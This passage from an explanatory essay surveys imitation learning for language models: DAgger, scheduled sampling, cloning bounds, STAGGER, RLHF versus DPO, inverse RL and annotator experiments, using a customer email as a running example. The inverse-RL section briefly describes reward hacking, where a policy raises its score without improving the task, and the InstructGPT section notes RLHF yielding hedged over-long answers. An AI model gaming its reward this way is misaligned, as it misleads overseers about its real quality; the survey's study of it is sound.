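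The 2% may not be achievable. The dataset becomes more varied as the learner gets into more kinds of trouble, and there may be no policy of the chosen type that can copy the expert in all of them. In that case regret can be zero while the error stays high. The guarantee also doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, although the textbook chapter reports that the method often works well outside the conditions of the theorem. Finally, the guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one picked from it at random, but not necessarily to the last one.

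### What one mistake costs

A low error rate on the learner's own situations still isn't enough to guarantee a good result, because a single error can be disastrous. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, which Duisterhof and colleagues call recoverability. It is the largest extra cost, over the rest of the task, of taking one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For DAgger, with enough rounds, they prove that some policy in the sequence satisfies

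J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1)

In this formula, ε is the best fixed policy's error on the situations collected over all the rounds, most of which the learner itself reached. It therefore differs from the ε in the bound for copying. The O(1) term doesn't grow with T as long as the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The proof uses runs in which the learner starts the task and the expert finishes it. The total cost is J(expert) if the expert takes over at the start and J(learner) if she never does. Delaying the handover by one step replaces one of her actions with one of the learner's. The two actions differ with a probability that averages ε over the task, and when they differ, the cost rises by at most u. Going from J(expert) to J(learner) takes T such delays, so the total difference is at most uTε.

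Duisterhof and colleagues compare a wide, flat field with a narrow mountain ridge. A misstep does almost no harm on the field, so u is small, but it is fatal on the ridge. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task even with the expert in charge, u is about as large as T. DAgger's bound of uTε is then no better than the T²ε for plain copying, because DAgger can teach a learner to recover only if the expert can recover.

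In the string of 0s and 1s, an expert who knows the right symbol for each position can get back in step immediately, so u is 1. A learner that can count positions can copy this. If it errs in 1% of the situations it reaches, the bound allows 1 extra mistake in 100 steps, ignoring the O(1) term. But a learner that sees only the last symbol can't tell that it is out of step, so DAgger doesn't help it. It errs in 28.7% of the situations it reaches, averaged over the 100 steps, so the bound is again 28.7 mistakes.

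For Mr Dunn's email, u depends on what the model can do. If it writes "4 May" in a draft, the expert can continue with "sorry, I mean 14 May", and the result is one clumsy sentence. If it has already sent the email, a second message might fix the problem, unless Mr Dunn has already taken 4 May off work. If it has deleted his order and there is no backup, even a perfect expert can do little.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

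Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks. Only the first, the racing game Super Tux Kart, had a human expert. The learner had to steer round a track that floats in space. It used a linear model that took in a 25-by-19-pixel image and updated the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

When the learner trained only on the person's own laps, more data didn't improve its driving. The laps were nearly all alike, so additional ones taught it little about recovery. According to the textbook chapter, this approach failed about three or four times per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that picks at random from a mixture of policies at each step, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. This is strong evidence that the kind of data mattered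 more than the amount, at least for one track and a very simple model.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each move. The learner received only features of the screen and its own recent actions. On randomly generated levels about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's best policy travelled 3,030 units on average. Plain copying levelled off at a much shorter distance, partly because Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from one. Under DAgger, the learner ran into obstacles and the planner supplied the right buttons to press there.

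The Mario experiment also included a small test of the mixing weight. Halving the weight each round produced the 3,030 units, while letting the learner act alone from the second round produced 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that, without help from the planner, early policies filled the dataset with many examples of Mario stuck in the same place. Reducing the weight by only 10% a round made learning much slower, and the policy was still improving when the experiment ended after 20 rounds.

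The last task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, from a dataset of about 6,600 words. A model that read each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Training it with the correct previous letter as an added input raised this to 83.6%. Training it with DAgger, which used the model's own guesses of the previous letter, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because the previous guess was a small part of the input and mattered far less than the image of the current letter.

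### Why a reference answer isn't an expert

Of these tasks, handwriting recognition seems the closest to language modelling, but the right answer at each position doesn't depend on the learner's earlier answers, whereas the right next word in an email depends on what has already been written. If the word is "boiler" and the learner misreads the "b" as an "h", the next letter is still "o". The labelled dataset can therefore serve as the expert.

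Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to give text models practice with their own mistakes without asking an expert anything new. They used recurrent networks, an older design that also writes one token at a time. For each token in a human-written reference answer, the training software randomly shows the model either that token or one the model generated. The odds favour the reference token at first and the model's own token later, much as DAgger's mixing weight moves control from expert to learner. At every position, though, the training target remains the next token of the reference.

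On a standard set of image captions, this raised the score on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with captions written by people, from 89.5 to 92.1. Bengio and colleagues also used the method in the system that won a captioning competition in 2015. On a task of turning sentences into parse trees, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1. However, using the model's own tokens from the start cut the caption score to 49.7 and often produced invalid parse trees.

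Suppose the reference is "I am sorry for the wait", and the model has generated "We" instead of "I". An expert would continue with "are", but scheduled sampling trains the model to write "We am" because it still takes the next word from the reference.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this problem is systematic. Suppose half of a firm's emails begin "I am" and half begin "We are". If the model is always given its own first word during training, the target for the second word is "am" half the time and "are" half the time, whichever first word it generated. The best it can do is ignore the first word, so half of its emails begin with "I are" or "We am". If a fair coin decides whether the model is given its own first word or the real one, a quarter of its emails begin with these errors. These are the best possible results under that training objective,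 so more data won't improve them. Maximum likelihood training, which is plain copying, would learn the correct pairs given enough data and a flexible enough model.

More generally, as scheduled sampling moves towards using only the model's own tokens, it rewards learning which tokens are common at each position and ignoring what came before. Huszár conceded that such a model may recover better from mistakes, because it ignores them. He suspected that scheduled sampling did well partly because training stopped before the model reached this solution. Bengio and colleagues thought that training on the model's own tokens alone did badly because the task was then too hard to learn, but the result is also what Huszár's analysis predicts. In another of their tests, replacing reference tokens with random words raised the caption score to 90.9, a gain about half as large as that from using the model's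 own tokens. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on damaged text of any kind.

Huszár also doubted that covariate shift was the main reason models wrote nonsense. Maximum likelihood penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something people write, but much less for giving some probability to things nobody writes. A model that is too simple to fit the data will therefore produce some nonsense even if its mistakes never compound. This probably matters less for today's large models, which fit text far better than the networks of 2015 did.

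A faithful version of DAgger for text would need targets that depend on what the learner has written. Bengio and colleagues mention a parsing algorithm, called a dynamic oracle, that adjusts its targets to the decisions the model has already made. A program can work out such targets from the rules of grammar, but there are no equivalent rules for writing an apology to a customer. A person or a capable model has to read the learner's text and decide how to continue it, and researchers have since used stronger models in this role to train tool-using agents. Asking a person for the next token at each of 150 points in an email would be impractical, so she would have to answer at fewer points or supply a whole turn at a time.

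The same distinction affects training on edits. If the annotator changes the date in the draft to "14 May" and adds an apology, the whole edited email is a good target. But a developer who trains the learner to continue its original opening with the annotator's later sentences can repeat the mistake of scheduled sampling. For example, if the annotator wrote "As I said, the part will come on the 14th", that sentence would make no sense after an opening that gives the 4th.

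### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a later criticism of scheduled sampling, that its training signal can't distinguish local errors from ones that cascade. DAgger has a related weakness because, like supervised fine-tuning, it counts every disagreement with the expert equally.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a learner driving near a cliff. If the learner drives off, the expert's advice from then on is simply to go straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner trained only to agree with the expert as often as possible may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

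Their alternative, AggreVaTe, measures how bad the consequences of each action are. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen step and tries an action. The expert then finishes the task, and the trainers record the total penalty from that point on. After many trials, the learner trains on all the data so far to choose actions after which the expert did well. An action that leads over the cliff gets a very high penalty, because not even the expert can save the car. In the email, trying "4" for the date would lead to an awkward correction or worse, while trying a synonym would make no difference.

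With enough rounds, the guarantee is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Tε

Here ε changes from a rate of disagreement to the average extra cost of the best available policy's actions over the lowest-cost actions, when the expert finishes the task afterward. There is no separate u because ε already includes the cost of each mistake. But the trainers need a way to measure cost, and a person has to complete a whole task to produce each training example.

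The method can also mislead a learner that is much weaker than the expert. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with a cliff on either side and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road easily, so in the records, turning onto it leads to good results. A learner that can't drive as well learns to take the short road too and eventually falls off, although it could have managed the long one.

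*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) applied a variant of AggreVaTe to language models, with no person involved. The learner starts a text, a "guide" model takes over partway through and finishes it, and an automatic reward function scores the result. When the task was to write positive film reviews, a GPT-2 learner scored higher than its guide, the much larger GPT-3. The learner had trained on the task's reward and the guide hadn't, which makes the result less surprising. But there would be no reason to expect a learner that only copied GPT-3's continuations to surpass it.

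## What theory says corrections and reward models add

Corrections take more work to collect than demonstrations, because the trainers have to run the learner and the expert has to respond to whatever situations it gets into. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that plain copying often needs far less data than its quadratic bound suggests, and that in general corrections can't improve on it. The bound had seemed to justify the extra work. Whether corrections improve on copying in practice depends partly on how one measures the work of labeling. It is similarly unclear what reward models add, since trainers could train the policy directly on the same comparisons.

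### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster and colleagues analyse behaviour cloning with log loss, the loss trainers already use for SFT. Let T be the number of steps in a task, R the largest total reward a run can earn, and n the number of demonstrations. The learner chooses from M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Suppose for now that the expert is deterministic, so she always takes the same action in the same situation.

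The older analysis bounded the learner's error one step at a time. After n demonstrations, the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of at most about log M / n per step. Over T steps, the chance of at least one disagreement can be T times higher, and a single disagreement can lose the whole reward R. The loss is therefore at most about RT log M / n.

The new analysis treats each run as a whole. The log loss on a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner would choose all of the expert's actions, so minimising it fits complete runs. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of the learner disagreeing with the expert anywhere in a run is only about log M / n. This chance is the same on the expert's runs and the learner's, because until they first disagree, both reach the same situations with the same probabilities. Covariate shift begins only after the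 first disagreement and can reduce the total reward by at most R.

The older analysis therefore counted the same risk twice by combining two worst cases that can't occur together. The error rate per step is as high as log M / n only if the learner's mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, while the extra factor of T is right only if they are spread out, with one per run.

Suppose T and R are both 100, log M is 10 (about 22,000 policies), and there are 1,000 demonstrations. Suppose also that the recoverability u, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over, is 1.

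| Guarantee | Formula, constants omitted | Loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis | RT log M / n | 100 |
| Cloning with log loss, new analysis | R log M / n | 1 |
| DAgger | uT log M / n | 1 |

The older guarantee is worthless here, because no policy can lose more than 100. The other two guarantees are equal. These figures are useful only for comparison, because they omit constants. With its constants restored, the new guarantee for cloning limits the loss to about 11 at 95% confidence.

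If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task correctly, R is 1 and cloning's guaranteed limit on loss falls to 0.01, however long the task is. DAgger's formula still gives a limit of 1 if a single mistake can ruin the task, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The formula is only an upper limit, so DAgger wouldn't necessarily perform worse than cloning.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method does better on every task. For any T and n, there is a task with a recoverability of 1 on which every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times T/n. For example, suppose 1 customer in 1,000 writes about a gas leak, and the firm has a special procedure for every step of that exchange. After 1,000 exchanges, there is a 37% chance that none was about a gas leak. The chance is the same whether the annotator or the model wrote the replies,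 because neither decides which customers write in.

The result depends on the learner using the same parameters at every step, as a language model does for every token. With a separate policy for each of the 100 steps, log M would rise from 10 to about 1,000. Cloning's guarantee would go back to 100, while DAgger's would stay at about 1, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs that interaction helps mostly dealt with separate policies for each step.

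Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with trained neural networks as the experts. With rewards scaled to keep the expert's total the same, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps hardly increased the learner's loss. But when a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order, its loss grew with length. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, and the expert network's weights grew as one would expect if that were true. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that T can matter in practice through log M, even when T doesn't appear in the formula.

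### Experts the model can't copy exactly

People aren't deterministic. An annotator who answers Mr Dunn on Monday and again on Friday will write two different emails. For such experts, the guarantee for cloning becomes, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

√(σ² log M / n) + R log M / n

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. It can be as large as R². The first term in the example is then 10, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If T and R both double, keeping the loss the same also takes four times as many. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows quadratically again, but Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods can't avoid this in general either.

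Most differences in wording have little effect on the reward, so choosing between "sorry" and "apologies" adds almost nothing to σ². Choosing whether to look up the delivery date adds a lot. If no single choice changes the expected reward by more than 1, σ² is at most 100 and the first term falls from 10 to 1.

A more restrictive assumption is realizability, meaning that one of the learner's candidate policies is exactly the expert's. This excludes models that are too simple for the task, and also experts with information the learner lacks, such as the planner in the Super Mario Bros. experiment. Similarly, if the annotator finds "14 May" in an order system the model can't access, no setting of the model's weights will reproduce her emails.

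Without realizability, the extra factor of T can return. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert at 1% of steps, cloning that only counts disagreements can lose as much as RT × 0.01, which is 100 in the example. Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee without the factor of T if the mismatch is small by a stricter measure, which compares the probabilities of whole runs. They leave open how much interaction helps when the model can't match the expert.

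One construction by Foster and colleagues does suggest an answer. In a task with two steps, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the right way to recover at the second step is simple. A learner that copies demonstrations has to learn the pattern, and needs more data the more complicated it is. DAgger can skip the pattern and learn how to recover, which takes a fixed number of runs. Similarly, an annotator might choose her opening sentences in ways that are hard to predict, while the model only needs to get from any reasonable opening to the right date. Foster and colleagues call their construction "somewhat contrived", but a milder version must often arise when limited models imitate people.

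Foster and colleagues also note that the experiments in which DAgger beat cloning generally didn't separate the effect of interaction from that of the loss. Ross and colleagues, for example, used a hinge loss, a different way of penalising wrong predictions. For language models, Foster and colleagues suspect that compounding errors come from trouble fitting the data rather than from a basic limit of next-token prediction. If so, better data or training might fix them without corrections.

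### Paying for each label

All of these results measure labelling cost in runs, so a run of 100 steps counts the same as a run of one step. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled situations instead. They assume that one correction costs C times as much as one step of a demonstration, where C is at least 1.

The STAGGER algorithm is DAgger with one label per round. In each round, the learner performs the task, the trainers pick one situation at random from that run, the expert gives the right action for it, and the learner updates. At the end, the trainers keep the policies from all the rounds and choose one at random each time the task is run. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, the loss after N labels is at most about uT log M / N.

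This formula looks the same as DAgger's, but N is the number of single labels, while n was the number of whole runs. If the trainers can afford 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, the same money buys 100,000 corrections when C is 1, and fewer when corrections cost more.

| Price of a correction (C) | Corrections for the same money | Guarantee for STAGGER | Guarantee for cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
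| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

STAGGER generally has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, meaning that corrections are cheap and a single mistake does little damage compared with the total reward at stake. On a pass-or-fail task in which one mistake can cause failure, R/u is 1, so this argument gives no reason to prefer corrections. But Li and Zhang show that, even on such tasks, a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole runs can match cloning's guarantee.

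Part of the gain comes from spreading the labels across many runs. STAGGER gets its 100,000 labels from 100,000 runs, so it would see about 100 gas leaks, while the cloner would see one on average. Li and Zhang assume that running the learner costs nothing. This is reasonable for a model that drafts replies to stored emails, but not for one that sends replies to real customers. C may also be high for text, since an annotator has to read most of a draft before she can correct one word in it. Li and Zhang mention that a short stretch of corrections may cost less than the same number of separate ones, which would favour asking her to correct a sentence or a whole turn at a time.

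Their second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that disagrees with any demonstration, then runs STAGGER on those that remain. Li and Zhang prove that its loss is at most about the smaller of two bounds, one that depends on the demonstrations and one on the corrections. With shared parameters, however, the demonstration bound can be up to T times larger than the guarantee for cloning. They conjecture that a better proof would remove this gap.

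The combination can also beat either source of data alone. Li and Zhang describe an agent on the edge of a cliff, where a wrong action is fatal. The right action usually keeps the agent on the edge, but occasionally takes it to a safe slope. From the slope, the right action leads back to the edge, and a wrong one leads to a rest area, where the agent stays unless it knows how to leave.

The expert never visits the rest area, so a cloner can avoid getting stuck there only by learning the right action at nearly every point on the slope. STAGGER can query the expert about how to leave the rest area, but its early policies keep falling off the cliff before reaching it. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a few corrections, including the one for the rest area. In a simulation with 200 places on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, it learned much faster than the other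 two when it started with 800 demonstrated steps. When it started with only 200, it still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope safely.

Li and Zhang also compared the methods on four robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with trained networks as experts. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on two easier tasks. When a correction cost twice as much as a demonstrated step, WARM-STAGGER did best with a suitable share of demonstrations, but a developer would have to find that share. The comparison also put cloning at a disadvantage, because a run lasted 1,000 steps and the budget in the WARM-STAGGER tests was 400 or 1,200 labels. The cloner therefore saw at most slightly more than one run, while the corrections came from hundreds. No people took part, so the experiments don't measure C for a human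 annotator.

### The same comparisons, used twice

A correction gives the learner new information about what the expert would do, whereas a reward model is trained on comparisons the trainers already have and adds no information to them. Even when it scores new responses from the policy, those scores contain no new human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ask why RLHF so often beats methods such as DPO, which train on the comparisons directly.

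In an idealised setting, training a separate reward model gives RLHF no advantage over DPO, because the two methods provably produce the same policy, however few comparisons there are. This result assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, that training finds the exact optimum in each case, and that the model can represent the optimal policy.

SPIN trains a model to prefer each demonstration to one of its own responses. Swamy and colleagues prove that a version of SPIN with a linear loss makes the same updates as SFT on average, because lowering the probability of the model's own samples has no net effect when they come from its current policy. The same reasoning applies if the better text is an edit of the model's draft. Any advantage of DPO on edits over SFT on the same edits must therefore come from the shape of DPO's loss, from less noisy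 updates, or from drafts from an older version of the model.

Swamy and colleagues also doubt that the usual argument for DAgger holds for language models, because a model can't delete a token it has written. But a model can correct itself in later text ("sorry, I mean 14 May"), and one with tools can often undo an action, so their doubt applies more to short answers than to agents.

To see whether the equivalence holds in practice, they trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise text, using a dataset of human comparisons. They trained one version on the comparisons directly with DPO. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the best to the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with the reward model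 won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often, whether they used all of the human data or only part of it. Using the reward model also improved a policy that had already been trained on the comparisons with DPO.

Several explanations fit this result poorly. Neither the algorithm nor the kind of penalty for moving away from the starting model can explain the gap, because both versions used the same ones. Nearly tripling the amount of data that the reward model labelled made almost no difference, so extra samples probably didn't help just by making training easier. The advantage over DPO alone remained when all the training pairs came from a single model, so it probably doesn't depend on reward models benefiting more from varied data.

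### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward model helps because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, one can judge a path just by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but finding a path from anywhere requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

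If a simple reward function explains the comparisons, a neural network will tend to learn it from relatively little data. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well by that reward function. It therefore searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward function, while DPO has to search all policies.

DPO fits a reward too, but it has to express that reward through the probabilities of single tokens. After "your part will arrive on", the right probability for "14" depends on the quality of all the emails that could follow. A separate reward model scores only the finished email. In theory, either kind of reward determines the other, but turning a score for whole emails into the right probability for each token requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. In Swamy and colleagues' tests, separate reward models also predicted human comparisons outside their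 training data better than DPO's implicit ones did.

They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the policy's best summary about as well as a reward model of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. They predicted that the reward model's advantage would disappear if the summaries were only two words long, because writing one would then be about as easy as judging it. The advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point. They also predicted that it would disappear if the score measured overlap with a particular reference summary, because a judge would then have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. In that test, the reward model gave no improvement.

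Both results support the argument, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the original comparisons already cover more of what the policy might write, and new samples add less. In the overlap test, a reward model has no access to the reference summary for a prompt it hasn't seen, so its scores are inaccurate, and training on inaccurate scores shouldn't help under any theory. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the other explanations may account for part of the gap. All their experiments were on summarisation and used GPT-4o or an automatic measure for the final evaluation.

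They expect the gap to be wider for agents and multi-turn conversations, where planning is harder. But the gap closes when judging requires checking a fact, such as the delivery date, and a reward model that can't look up the date adds nothing on that point.

### What RLHF imitates

The equivalence between RLHF and fitting the data suggests that RLHF is a kind of imitation. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues conclude in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution behind the preference data. They propose a method, DIL, that optimises the imitation objective directly, and report that it outperforms existing methods on several benchmarks.

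In one sense, RLHF also imitates people, but it copies how often they would choose each output rather than how they write. Suppose there are only two possible emails, the reference model writes them equally often, the penalty for departing from that model has a strength of 1, and the polite email scores 2 points more than the other. Under the formula for the best policy, RLHF then produces the polite email 88% of the time, which is also how often the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will choose it. If annotators pick long emails out of habit, the policy will favor long emails, even if every annotator writes short ones.

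SFT and RLHF also differ in how they copy, which Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, explain using the two directions of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward direction, which averages over the expert's texts and heavily penalises a model that gives any of them a low probability. This makes the model mode-covering, meaning it spreads its probability over everything the expert does. The reverse direction averages over the model's own texts and heavily penalises it for writing what the expert wouldn't. This makes the model mode-seeking, so it may reproduce one thing the expert does and leave out the rest. Swamy and colleagues show that the reinforcement learning step of RLHF minimises the reverse direction, with the imaginary writer as the expert.

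Suppose a very simple model imitates the earlier firm, whose emails begin "I am" or "We are" equally often, but has to choose the two words independently. In the forward direction, it does best by using each word half the time, so half of its emails begin "I are" or "We am". In the reverse direction, it does best by always writing "I am", or always "We are", which avoids mistakes but loses half of the variety. A model that could choose the words together would match the firm's emails exactly under either objective. The direction therefore matters most when realizability fails, or when there is too little data to learn the expert's policy.

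Minimising the reverse direction on demonstrations is harder, because nobody knows the probability that the annotator would have written a given email. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a classifier to tell her emails from the model's. If an email is three times as likely to come from her as from the model, an ideal classifier gives it a 75% chance of being hers. The reward is the logarithm of the odds, here log 3 ≈ 1.1. An email equally likely to come from either gets a reward of 0. Training alternates between updating the model to increase this reward and retraining the classifier on the model's new emails. Ideally, this ends when the classifier can no longer tell the model's emails from hers.

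A classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the learner's own outputs gives developers a reward model without any comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar recommend this partly because comparisons are noisy and firms often can't send private data to outside annotators. Repeated retraining is unstable and takes a lot of compute, so they propose learning the reward once and extrapolating from it. They also warn of reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward without getting better at the task. The demonstrations usually come from a person or a stronger model, and the classifier can detect any difference between that source and the learner. If the annotator always signs off with "Kind regards", the classifier may reward that phrase more than getting a date right. Sun and van der Schaar report strong results on Anthropic's data for helpfulness and harmlessness.

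Like DAgger, this method trains the model on text it wrote, but the annotator never responds to that text. Once the model has sent Mr Dunn the wrong date, the classifier can only score what follows by how closely it resembles the annotator's demonstrations, which may not show how to recover from such a mistake.

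## Experiments with human annotators

The theory doesn't show how well demonstrations, corrections and comparisons work when real people supply them. Annotators have written, criticised, corrected and ranked text in many experiments, but the two OpenAI experiments that made RLHF the standard method didn't use the same amount of human work for each method.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People who write long posts often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), so the demonstrations cost nothing. After filtering, the dataset had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which the SFT models learned to copy. For RLHF, paid labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries. These summaries came from the SFT models, later policies and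 the people who had written the posts.

Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times its size 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better still. On a seven-point scale, its summaries got the top mark 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters.

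Labellers preferred the RLHF models' summaries partly because they were longer and could cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at the larger model size. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to those written by the posters about 65% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models by asking labellers to improve some summaries with the smallest edits they could. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). But it favoured longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. They used these edits only for testing, and suggested training on edits as future work.

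They also varied the strength of the KL penalty, using an earlier reward model. As the policy moved further from the SFT model, its summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that labellers liked less. RLHF's advantage therefore depended on a well-chosen penalty. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the work on the open Pythia models at several sizes, so the method doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

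### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to the much wider range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. Labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger but had received no training on demonstrations or comparisons.

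The model might have learned only the tastes of the forty contractors who supplied its training data. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired other labellers who had supplied none, and their preferences were similar. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so neither figure could be much higher.

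RLHF lowered the model's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, though mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training recovered most of the loss. It also led the model to give long, hedged answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility. If so, a consistent bias passed from people to the reward model and then to the policy.

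The SFT baseline's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which would normally be a reason to stop, but further passes improved both its reward-model score and people's ratings. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes and chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, so the baseline also benefited slightly from the comparisons used to train the reward model. The effect of the extra passes suggests that predicting an annotator's exact words is a poor measure of whether people will like the result.

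### What the comparisons left unequal

In both experiments, the RLHF models were trained on all the data the SFT models had and much more. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The comparisons covered another dataset of 33,000 prompts with at least four responses each, so labellers had to read at least 132,000 responses. If they had spent that time writing more demonstrations or correcting the same responses, the SFT model would presumably have improved too, but nobody knows by how much.

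Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their training set took thousands of hours to label, and that the expense prevented them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations as a baseline. Their result therefore shows that comparisons are worth adding to a set of free demonstrations, but not that an hour spent comparing is worth more than an hour spent writing demonstrations.

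The free demonstrations weren't especially good either. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, later paid experienced annotators to summarise posts from the same dataset. Evaluators preferred the new summaries to the posters' own 72% of the time. An SFT model trained on many thousands of summaries this good would have been a stronger baseline.

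RLHF also trained the policy on its own outputs, which SFT did not. Some of the gain may have come from this on-policy training rather than from the comparisons. Separating the two effects would require a third group of models, trained on labellers' corrections of the models' own responses, and neither experiment included one.

The methods also used different amounts of computing, though this matters less. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation) and training the largest InstructGPT model took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

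### A weak teacher makes copying look worse

Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* how the choice of teacher can distort such comparisons. Both the demonstrations and the judgements came from models rather than human annotators. Many developers at the time first fine-tuned a model on responses written by GPT-3.5, then trained it further on GPT-4's comparisons of responses. The second stage seemed to bring a large improvement.

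The existing two-stage pipelines used GPT-4 only in the second stage, and a much weaker model wrote the demonstrations for the first. When Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the demonstrations as well, SFT alone outperformed these pipelines. They concluded that nearly all of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from using a weaker teacher for the demonstrations. The size of the gain also varied a lot between base models, so this doesn't prove that the second stage is useless in general.

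The summarisation experiment had a similar imbalance. Reddit posters wrote the example summaries, and trained, closely supervised labellers judged the model's output. The explanation fits InstructGPT less well, because the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses.

### Comments that a model turns into corrections

Scheurer and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on equal numbers of examples. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, one annotator chose the better of two model-written summaries, commented on the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary of her own. The comments supplied the data for Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which works as follows:

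1. The model writes a draft.
2. A person writes a comment on it, in whatever form she likes.
3. A second language model receives the post, the draft and the comment, and writes five refinements.
4. A language model judges whether each refinement incorporates the comment. A refinement's score is the probability that the model answers "yes", averaged over five wordings of the question, and the trainers keep the one with the highest score.
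5. The learner trains by SFT to produce the chosen refinement from the post alone, without the draft or the comment.
6. The trainers can repeat all of this with drafts from the improved learner.

If its steps are repeated, ILF resembles DAgger, with a model translating the person's comment into the action the expert would have taken, but the main experiment ran only one round. The drafts and refinements came from FeedME, a version of GPT-3 already tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI didn't allow outsiders to fine-tune FeedME, so the experiment fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on corrections to another model's mistakes.

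Evaluators then compared each method's summaries of 698 new posts with the annotators' summaries:

| Method | How often evaluators preferred its summary to the annotator's |
|---|---|
| FeedME, with no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3, trained on FeedME's drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3, trained on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3, trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

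ILF's lead over training on the annotators' summaries is small relative to the standard error of each figure, which is nearly 2 points. But ILF also led with 100 and 1,000 examples. Any lead is surprising, because the annotators' summaries were generally better than the refinements. They addressed the most important fault raised in the comment 74% of the time, even though the annotators weren't writing them as repairs, compared with 57% for the refinements.

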